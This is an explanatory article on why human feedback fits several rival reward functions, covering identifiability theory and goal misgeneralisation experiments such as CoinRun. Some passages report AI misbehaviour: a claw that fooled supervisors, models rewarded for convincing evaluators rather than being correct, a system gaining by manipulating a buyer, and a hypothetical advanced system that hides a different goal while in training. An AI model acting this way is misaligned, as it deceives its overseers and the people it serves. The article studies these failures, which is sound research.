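# When the same human feedback fits several conflicting reward functions: misgeneralisation and its detection

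## How human feedback becomes a reward function

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acquires its objective from people's judgements instead of from a rule that a programmer writes. A judgement may be a recording of someone doing the task, a score out of five, or a click on the better of two answers. Developers use these judgements to fit a *reward function*, which gives each state, action or outcome a number, higher where it is better, and then train the system to collect as much reward as it can. The approach exists because much of what people want from software is hard to define in code. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the best-known version of the method to this difficulty. That version became famous with ChatGPT, and companies still use it, alongside newer methods, to train language models.

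People judge only a finite number of cases, so their judgements usually fit more than one reward function. If these functions agree on every case that people judged, no error shows up in training, and the finished system may follow one that its designers would have rejected had they seen it.

### Rewards and policies

Lambert introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward function gives 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. A sensible policy here is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The policy is close to random at first, so the temperature swings wildly, but over many rounds of trial and error, training shifts the policy towards whatever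 earns more points. The designer controls the policy only through the reward function, so a mistake in that function directly affects how the system behaves.

With a language model, the state is the user's prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the reward comes once per answer. No one can write a points rule for "helpful answer" as one can for "within two degrees of 70". Developers therefore use a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements to predict how people would score an output. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained a language model on roughly 10,000 example answers, most of them by human writers. It then fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and finally trained the language model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because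 the reward model only approximates what people want.

### Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons

A demonstration is an example of the task done well, such as a path that a person steers a robot along or an answer that a person writes. A rating is a number for a single output, such as 4 out of 5 for being "correct, clear and useful". In a pairwise comparison, a labeller sees two outputs and chooses the better one. In some early projects, labellers rated the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each response to "A" or "B" before training.

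*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats different kinds of human feedback alike, as choices from a set of options by a person who tends to pick what has more reward. Someone who compares two trajectories (full sequences of states and actions) and prefers the first supplies one inequality, $r(\xi_1) \geq r(\xi_2)$. Someone who gives a demonstration has in effect preferred it to every other trajectory they could have produced, and so supplies many inequalities. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six kinds of feedback, including ratings. On this view, feedback only rules out some reward functions, and the developer works with those that remain.

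How much ambiguity about the reward function remains depends partly on the kind of feedback. For reward functions that are weighted sums of features, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave strictly less "reward ambiguity" than demonstrations. A demonstration only compares the best trajectories with others from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can rank any two trajectories. Language-model developers give up part of this advantage because their labellers usually compare two answers to the same prompt.

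Asking people to compare answers is practical because they find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But a comparison is only relative. If both answers are wrong, the labeller picks the less wrong one.

AI systems now do much of this work. Lambert reports that they have largely replaced human writers as a source of example answers, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset. Conflicting reward functions can still fit the feedback when an AI is the judge, because it also produces a finite list of verdicts on particular cases.

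### From a choice to a number

To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and assumes that people choose the higher-scoring answer more often, though not always:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the probability that a labeller prefers A is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or about $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. A reward gap of 1 thus means a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the answer with the higher reward. The chance is 50% with no gap, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3.

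During training, developers use the formula in reverse to find scores that make the labellers' recorded choices probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the network to make the average penalty small.

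The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% probability as scores of 2 and 1, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two pairs. A statistical treatment with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), states the general result that pairwise data identify only reward differences. This particular ambiguity is harmless because adding 100 to every score doesn't change the ranking, and statisticians remove it by convention.

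A developer can't infer from comparisons how much labellers value a feature that never differs between the answers compared. A reward function might add up weighted features of an answer, such as accuracy and politeness. If the two answers in every comparison are equally polite, the weight on politeness doesn't affect the difference in their rewards. The labellers' choices therefore fit a reward function with a positive weight on politeness as well as they fit one with a negative weight. The developer discovers which one training produced when the answers begin to differ in politeness.

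### Several reward functions, one body of feedback

Stuart Armstrong, of the company Aligned AI, gives the example of developers who train an AI system on videos of happy people to convey what they want from it. One reward function that fits this training gives a higher number when more people are happy, and another gives a higher number when there are more videos of happy people. Armstrong says the second is more compatible with the training, presumably because the system received videos. If he is right, choosing the reward function that fits best would select the wrong one.

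*Reward multiplicity* occurs when several reward functions fit the same feedback but reward different behaviour in situations on which nobody gave feedback. These functions are called *rival reward functions*. A reward function's *extrapolation* is what it implies about those situations, and rivals differ only in their extrapolations. A system is *out of distribution* when it meets kinds of situations that were absent or very rare in training.

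Many such situations do no harm. The two reward functions that fit the happy videos would still agree if the cameras were sharper, or if the happy people lived in a country that none of the videos showed. They would disagree if the system had a budget that it could spend either on a village clinic or on a studio full of smiling actors. The first would give more reward for the clinic, and the second for the studio. This is a *distinguishing situation*, one in which two rival reward functions give the most reward to different behaviour. A single human verdict on it would rule out one of them, but the developer has to think of the situation before anyone can judge it.

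In the happy-videos case, the designers' *intended goal* is happy people. More videos would be a *proxy goal*, another goal that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also allows an inexact match in its definition, requiring only that a proxy goal lead to similar behaviour in *most* training situations and to radically different behaviour in some new ones.

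The idea has several names. Statisticians call it unidentifiability, because the data cannot single out one set of parameters. Machine learning researchers usually call it underspecification, because a training procedure could return any of several equally accurate models. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls it goal-environment ambiguity, because the training environment is compatible with more than one goal.

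### Wrong feedback, ambiguous feedback and lost competence

A trained system may misbehave because the feedback itself was wrong, not only because the feedback fits several reward functions. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match the designer's actual preferences. They cite a simulated robot claw that was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on screen, and the human supervisors rewarded it. This is *misspecification* because the supervisors approved of behaviour they did not want.

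Suppose instead that the claw had actually grasped the ball in every clip the supervisors approved. All their verdicts would have been correct, but two reward functions would have fitted them equally well: "the ball is in the claw" and "the ball looks as if it is in the claw". This is a case of multiplicity, which more careful supervisors would not have resolved.

The remaining possibility is that the system stops acting competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both this failure and a failure of goal in the same agent. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. It gains reward for a correct sphere and loses reward for an incorrect one. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers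 then flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they restored the view and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed the anti-expert and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe that reward as it went.

The upside-down agent had lost its competence. The other agent's failure was *goal misgeneralisation*, which means behaving competently out of distribution in pursuit of a goal other than the intended one. This failure led to a lower reward, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random in this world usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. The feedback had been correct throughout, but it fit both "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the bot".

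Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean a task that the system's behaviour can be described as doing well. They do not claim that the system represents the task internally or wants anything. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is able to do the intended task in the new setting; otherwise they would count it as a loss of competence.

It matters which failure has occurred because each needs a different fix. Better judges help with misspecification, and more varied training helps when a system can no longer do the task. When several reward functions fit the feedback, the developer needs feedback on a situation where they disagree, in this case some training with an unreliable partner. Ngo and colleagues point out that the usual improvements can make matters worse. If a system plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward, a better world model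 will reduce its blunders, but if the reward model is wrong, it will also make the system more effective at achieving the wrong goal.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misspecification from misgeneralisation in the same way. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators without making the answers correct more often. Its example of misgeneralisation is a game agent that ran to a coin's usual place after the researchers had moved the coin. The distinction is harder to make outside the laboratory. Shah and colleagues conjecture that InstructGPT's competent answers to questions about committing crimes came from misgeneralisation, and Ngo and colleagues call the example speculative. Deciding whether it was misgeneralisation would require knowing what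 the labellers had rewarded.

### What the data leave open and what the system does

Multiplicity, a property of the data, and misgeneralisation, a behaviour of a trained system, can each occur without the other, at least on a strict definition of multiplicity such as the one Friedl and colleagues give. They call a training environment ambiguous between two reward functions if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution of situations used in training. An agent misgeneralises if it performs optimally in training but, on new distributions, performs optimally for some other reward function and very badly for the intended one. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous between the intended reward function and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere, a training method that may return any agent with optimal training performance may return one that misgeneralises.

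The result shows that this may happen but gives no probability, and real training methods do not treat the candidates equally. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to the network's inductive biases, meaning its built-in leanings towards some solutions, and to chance, such as the random values from which training starts. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for a way to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from its training alone. It covers agents from over 100 training set-ups, each tested in more than 250 such environments.

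Misgeneralisation has also occurred in experiments where the data did contain the answer. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, with monsters present for nearly all of that time, so gathering shields was useful. In 200-step tests, the agent usually outlived the monsters but kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. During training it had been rewarded for apples and never for shields. This was evidence that shields were not good in themselves, but an agent that ignored it still scored well. Training on 100-step episodes, long enough for the monsters to disappear, fixed the problem.

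Longer or more varied training may not always be enough. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) imagine two very advanced systems. One does what its designers intend, while the other has a different goal but knows it will be penalised if this shows, so it behaves identically throughout training. Although extra training situations would distinguish the shield-gatherer from a properly trained agent, they would not distinguish these two systems as long as the second could tell that it was still in training.

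## A person whose choices fit opposite reward functions

A café offers a customer tea or coffee every morning, and she always takes tea. The natural explanation is that she prefers tea and picks what she prefers. Her choices fit just as well if she prefers coffee and always picks the drink she likes less, or if she has no preference and takes tea out of habit. Her reward function is $R$ under the first explanation, $-R$ under the second, and zero for everything under the third.

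This ambiguity is worse than the one in the happy-videos case, where one human verdict on the clinic and the studio would have ruled out a rival reward function. $R$ and $-R$ recommend different drinks every morning, but the customer's choice rules out neither, because an observer who sees only the choice doesn't know how it relates to what she wants.

### Splitting a person into wants and reasoning

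*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's reward function from their actions. It models the person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The person's policy is $\pi = p(R)$, and the system must recover both $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$ alone.

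The proof grants the system perfect knowledge of $\pi$. It can already predict what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would add nothing. Even then, every reward function remains possible, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$ regardless. Some of the pairs that fit are absurd but easy to write down:

- an indifferent planner, which outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function, paired with a reward of zero everywhere;
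- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of that reward function.

A more troubling rival comes from the very explanation that a sensible observer would accept. Take that pair, $(p, R)$, and define $-p$ as the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

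$$-p(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so the pair $(-p, -R)$ also fits everything the person does.

A system that acts on the wrong pair can do badly by the person's own standards. *Regret* is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and others proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. By this theorem, any policy's regret is at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function. With two options and rewards between −1 and 1, a system that always picks the same option risks a regret of 2, the maximum. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and the system can't guarantee anything lower as long as no reward function is ruled out.

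### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, can rule out the theory that the customer wants coffee and always acts against that desire. They use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

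In any pair that fits the person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy $\pi$, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. The three absurd pairs consist of $\pi$ and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum complexity. The opposite pair $(-p, -R)$ is two minus signs longer than $(p, R)$. These results hold for programming languages in which operations such as negation and picking a maximum are short. Someone could design a language that gives the right answer a one-character name, but they would need to know the right answer first.

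Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They cite an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of a person has to include how strong this bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Much of that information isn't in $\pi$, because it depends on judging which behaviour is a mistake. People disagree about this across and within cultures. In one study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

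This part of the argument is a conjecture with only qualitative support, but the case against relying on simplicity hardly depends on it. Even if the sensible pair were as simple as any pair that fits, it would be at most slightly simpler than the absurd pairs, and about as simple as its own negative.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the idea work either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy it copies. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

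### Assuming that people are roughly rational

The self-defeating customer seems implausible, so the system could assume that people tend to choose what they want. The Bradley-Terry formula already includes this assumption. Multiplying the reward gap in the formula by a parameter $\beta$, which represents how reliably people choose the higher-scoring answer, makes it explicit. With $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 1, the labeller chooses A 73% of the time, as before. With $\beta = -1$ and a gap of −1, the product is the same, so the labeller still chooses A 73% of the time. Comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases, and developers rule out the negative $\beta$ by assumption.

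Researchers call a person *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational, if they may take any action but take better actions more often, according to a formula of this shape. This assumption rules out $-R$, but it treats all mistakes as random, whereas people tend to repeat the same mistakes. If a shopper bids more for chocolate because the last digits of her social security number are high, a system that models her errors as random will overestimate how much she likes chocolate.

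Some researchers have added specific biases to the model, including short-sighted planning and risk aversion. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Chan and colleagues tried many models from behavioural psychology in 2021. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. This is decent evidence that better psychology helps. It doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, since psychologists had to decide what counts as a bias before anyone could put it into a model.

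A system could instead try to learn the biases from data. If it learns the planner and the reward function together from one stream of behaviour, it faces the problem of the opposite pair. It can avoid this by first learning the planner on tasks where the reward is already known, then using that planner to infer the reward elsewhere. This requires someone to supply the reward for the first set of tasks, and people to reason in the same way on both sets. Rohin Shah and others learned the two parts in separate steps in a 2019 experiment and, according to Skalse and Abate, met significant practical difficulties.

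One could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, a hand that only four tens can beat. She calls rather than folds. She may want money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to win Bob's heart by letting him win a large pot, and think from his confident play that he does hold them. In this hand, the two reward functions are negatives of each other, and Alice is rational under both. If she were a program, one could read her code and see whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour. But the reader would have to trust that a variable named "cards" stands for cards, and a human brain has no variable names to read.

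Alice's friends would probably find out what she wanted by watching her on other evenings, for instance when she knew what Bob was holding. People make such judgements about each other all the time and often agree. To reconcile this with the theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they can't have learned from observing behaviour alone. This makes the result less bleak, because a small set of such assumptions might be enough for a system to infer the rest, although the paper leaves open what they are.

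This ambiguity matters more when the system can influence the person. Suppose it shows someone a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product. She may be rational and now want the product, or she may want what she always wanted and the advertisement overrode her judgement. Her behaviour fits both hypotheses. A system that maximises expected reward may gain from manipulating her if it gives even a small probability to the first hypothesis, because it can choose to instil a want that is easy to satisfy.

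### What remains open when rationality is known

Suppose, then, that someone has settled the matter of rationality, and that the system knows the person always acts optimally. It still can't recover a unique reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In the simplest version, each state has its own reward and the person discounts the future, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

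$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0.$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, under the person's usual action and under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total discounted reward from each state if the person carries on as usual. The condition requires that the person never gain by doing $a$ once and then returning to their usual policy. Many reward functions satisfy it, and $R = 0$ always does, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty on large rewards. This selects one candidate without adding evidence that it is the right one.

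Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that no experiment could remove from ambiguity that a better experiment would remove. They call an ambiguity *representational* if the reward functions differ only in their units. For example, subtracting 1 from rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which leads to the same behaviour in every environment. They also include the all-zero function in this category because it fits any behaviour in any number of environments.

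The other ambiguity is *experimental*. Their example is an agent in a small grid of squares with walls. Wherever it starts, the agent takes a shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding too. In another layout, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which gives an idea of how much more x is worth.

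If the experimenter can redesign the environment at will, Amin and Singh need few experiments. They first have the agent choose one state from each of many pairs at once, then pair up the winners and repeat until only the best state is left. The same procedure with the losers finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between getting that state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent gives the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 states and a precision of 1%, each of the three stages takes about 7 experiments, for a total of about 21.

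Real experimenters have less freedom. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With the best method that used a single layout, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged more than 5. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks and aims to find reward functions that carry over to new ones.

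No number of new layouts would help with the self-defeating customer, however, because an agent that always does the opposite of what it wants will do so in every maze. Amin and Singh's experiments only work on the assumption that the agent is optimal.

### Two outcomes with the same average

Amin and Singh attach rewards to states. Letting the reward for an action depend on what happens next adds more ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal chance, and the alternative is worth 0.5 for certain. One reward function gives the outcomes (1, 1), and another gives them (2, 0). The action is worth 1 on average under both, so it is the better choice under both. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to outcome 2, it is still the better choice under the first function, where it is worth 1, but not under the second, where it is worth 0.

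| Reward for outcomes 1 and 2 | Value at equal chances | Value if outcome 2 is certain | Choice after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | the action |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | the alternative |

Watching a rational person in the original environment could never have separated these functions, because she chooses by the average. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the difference between them *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed:

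$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R_1(s,a,s') - R_2(s,a,s')\bigr) = 0$$

Here $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, so the differences between the two functions average to zero. Redistribution also allows any reward for outcomes that never occur.

Even a small change in the environment can flip the recommendation. With (2, 0), it flips only when the chance of outcome 1 falls below 25%. But (31, −29) also averages 1 at equal chances, and if the chance of outcome 1 drops from 50% to 49%, the action's value under this function falls to $0.49 \times 31 - 0.51 \times 29 = 0.40$ and the recommendation flips. With more extreme numbers, an even smaller change is enough. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can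 give an action any average value. This matters for a robot that learns its reward in a simulator whose physics is slightly inaccurate.

The theorem shows that the data guarantee nothing. A learning method that favours moderate rewards is unlikely to learn (31, −29), but it could easily learn (2, 0). Assigning the reward to the action alone removes the ambiguity but only hides the problem, because the action would keep its value of 1 even after its outcomes had changed to something the person hates.

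### Potential shaping

Some differences between reward functions cancel out however the outcomes fall. The best-known is *potential shaping*. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to its reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it at the next step, once the extra delay is discounted. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, the negative of the starting state's potential. The total discounted reward of every trajectory from the same start changes by this same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

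The cancellation depends on using the same $\gamma$ throughout. Suppose a person can take 10 now or wait one step for 11. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting is worth 9.9, so she takes the 10. Now give the waiting state a potential of 20. The shaped function gives her $0.9 \times 20 = 18$ when she starts to wait and $11 - 20 = -9$ when the wait ends. At $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting is still worth $18 - 8.1 = 9.9$. But a system that plans with $\gamma = 0.8$ will value waiting at $18 - 7.2 = 10.8$, so it will wait. Under the original function, it would value waiting at only 8.8 and prefer the 10 by a wider margin than she does.

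Skalse and Abate measure how bad such mismatches can get on a scale from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for a reward function and its negative. In the environment where the system learned the reward, the ambiguity left by a noisily rational person has size 0. It rises to 1 if the discount factor or the effects of actions change at all, except that changing the discount factor makes no difference where actions don't affect what happens next. So even when the system knows how rational the person is, reward functions that fit her choices equally well can be opposites in a slightly different environment.

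### What each kind of feedback determines

For many kinds of feedback, Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what a system could not learn about the reward function, even with unlimited data from a fixed environment.

| What the system observes | What it still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that leaves the optimal actions unchanged, including how bad the other actions are |
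| The full policy of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping, and the division of reward among an action's possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only the reward for transitions that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and the reward for unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments everything but the order of single-step rewards and which of them are zero |

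Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. Under the logistic formula, a labeller who chooses A over B 73% of the time reveals a reward gap of 1, and one who does so 95% of the time reveals a gap of 3. A labeller who never errs would choose A every time in both cases. Her answers may show that she prefers A to B and B to C, but not whether she would prefer B to an even chance of A or C, which a system needs to know whenever outcomes are uncertain. Noise has this advantage only if labellers err exactly as the formula predicts and there are enough repeated comparisons to measure how often they err.

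The surprisingly strong result in the third row of the table depends on comparing stretches of different lengths, even a single step with no steps at all. If someone added 100 to the reward for every step, longer stretches would gain more, and the difference would show up in the comparisons. Labellers who compare two finished answers from a language model don't get to make such comparisons.

Combining two kinds of feedback helps if each rules out some reward functions that the other can't. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback leave much the same ambiguity about the reward function within one environment, so they too suggest collecting feedback in several environments.

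### Harmless for one purpose and harmful for another

Not all of this ambiguity needs fixing. Skalse and colleagues count it as harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that use. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes no difference to a system that just looks for the best policy. But it matters when developers add a penalty for drifting from a starting model, as they do with language models, because the penalty then counts for a tenth as much relative to the reward.

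Demonstrations of optimal behaviour are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but training often produces a suboptimal one. Suppose one reward function gives 10, 9 and 0 to three plans and another gives them 10, 0 and 9. A system that finds the best plan will do equally well with either function, but one that reaches only the second-best plan under the wrong function will earn 0 instead of 9. Skalse and colleagues therefore think it prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies and not just the identity of the best one.

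### When the model of the person is wrong

So far the system has had a correct model of how choices depend on reward. No real model of a human is correct, so Skalse and Abate ask how wrong one may be before the inference fails. They find that a system which assumes perfect optimality can't tolerate any error. A system which assumes noisy rationality can tolerate some. It will still learn a reward function with the right optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. It will get the full ranking of policies right only if she is noisily rational exactly as the formula describes, though the value of $\beta$ may be wrong. Even then $\beta$ has to be positive, so the system still gets the self-defeating customer's reward function wrong.

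Errors about the discount factor are much more dangerous. However small the error, Skalse and Abate can't rule out a distance of at least 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one, which they consider very large. The same holds for small errors about what the person's actions lead to. In the choice between 10 now and 11 later, if the person discounts at 0.8 and the system assumes 0.9, the function with 18 and −9 fits her choice to take the 10, but at her own discount factor waiting has the higher value under that function. Researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and there is a good deal of psychological evidence that people don't discount by a constant factor.

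Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behaviour, such as those from watching someone for a limited time. These too can lead to a completely wrong reward function, but the proof only shows this happening when the person is nearly indifferent. With $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 0.004 makes someone choose tea 50.1% of the time, and the opposite gap makes it 49.9%. Telling these apart would require observing a very large number of breakfasts. A system could avoid the problem by ruling out reward functions this close to zero, and getting such a weak preference wrong would rarely matter much.

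A system may also be wrong about which options the person had. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that this mistake can be catastrophic. If the café ran out of coffee months ago, the customer's choice of tea is no evidence that she prefers tea to coffee, however rational she is.

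## Game agents trained towards a coin, a line or a coloured shape

In a video game, the designers can write the reward function into the code, so the agent gets the correct reward every time without relying on human raters. Several goals can still fit everything that happens in training. Game agents are useful for studying this because they are small. Each agent in this section took between forty minutes and a couple of days to train, so researchers could move one object, or repeat the training run, and see what changed.

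### A coin that was always in the same place

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising a route. They then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only by accident. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first experimental demonstration of an "objective robustness failure", which they called goal misgeneralisation in the paper's later version.

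"Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward on every training level. A level with the coin somewhere else is a distinguishing situation, and a small share of such levels can change what the agent learns. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The agent ran past the coin less often as that share rose, and even 2% cut this failure to about a third. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. These results help a designer who already suspects that the coin's position is the problem.

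The failure can be hard to detect from the agent's score. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude policy that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava, so its score isn't good evidence that it had partly learned to seek the coin. Its behaviour was clearer evidence of the failure. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

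*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses this kind of test to define what an agent intends. The test puts the coin directly in front of the agent. If the agent still travels to the end of the level, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many positions does not make the trip, so by this definition it intended to get the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin when it is moved may have learned to reach the wall at the end of the level or simply to move right. To find out which, Koch and colleagues separately examined the agent's *actor*, which chooses actions, and its *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers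 then made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the actor carried on through the wall in all 114 trials.

The coin, the wall and the rightward direction all fitted the training levels as possible goals. The agent's critic learned to value the wall and its policy learned to move right, and both were wrong. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

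### More keys than the agent needed

Koch and colleagues also built a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opened chests earn reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and it made sense to collect them all. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

In the test, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though this only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests closed.

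"Collect keys" fits the training data less well than "get to the end" did in CoinRun, because keys never earned a reward by themselves. But collecting keys had worked well enough in training, as gathering shields had for the agent that kept doing so.

Deciding whether an agent has the wrong goal or has just lost its competence takes some judgement. Koch and colleagues tried to replace that judgement with a calculation on a 20-by-20 grid. They compared how well two kinds of explanation predict a path. One assumes that the agent is heading for a particular square, with some mistakes. The other assumes that it has no destination and follows a fixed rule for turning at walls and other kinds of square. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a path that led directly to the goal's old position, and about 7% to a path that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start.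 However, the researchers scripted these paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. It also needs a list of possible goals in advance.

### Why training might favour one goal

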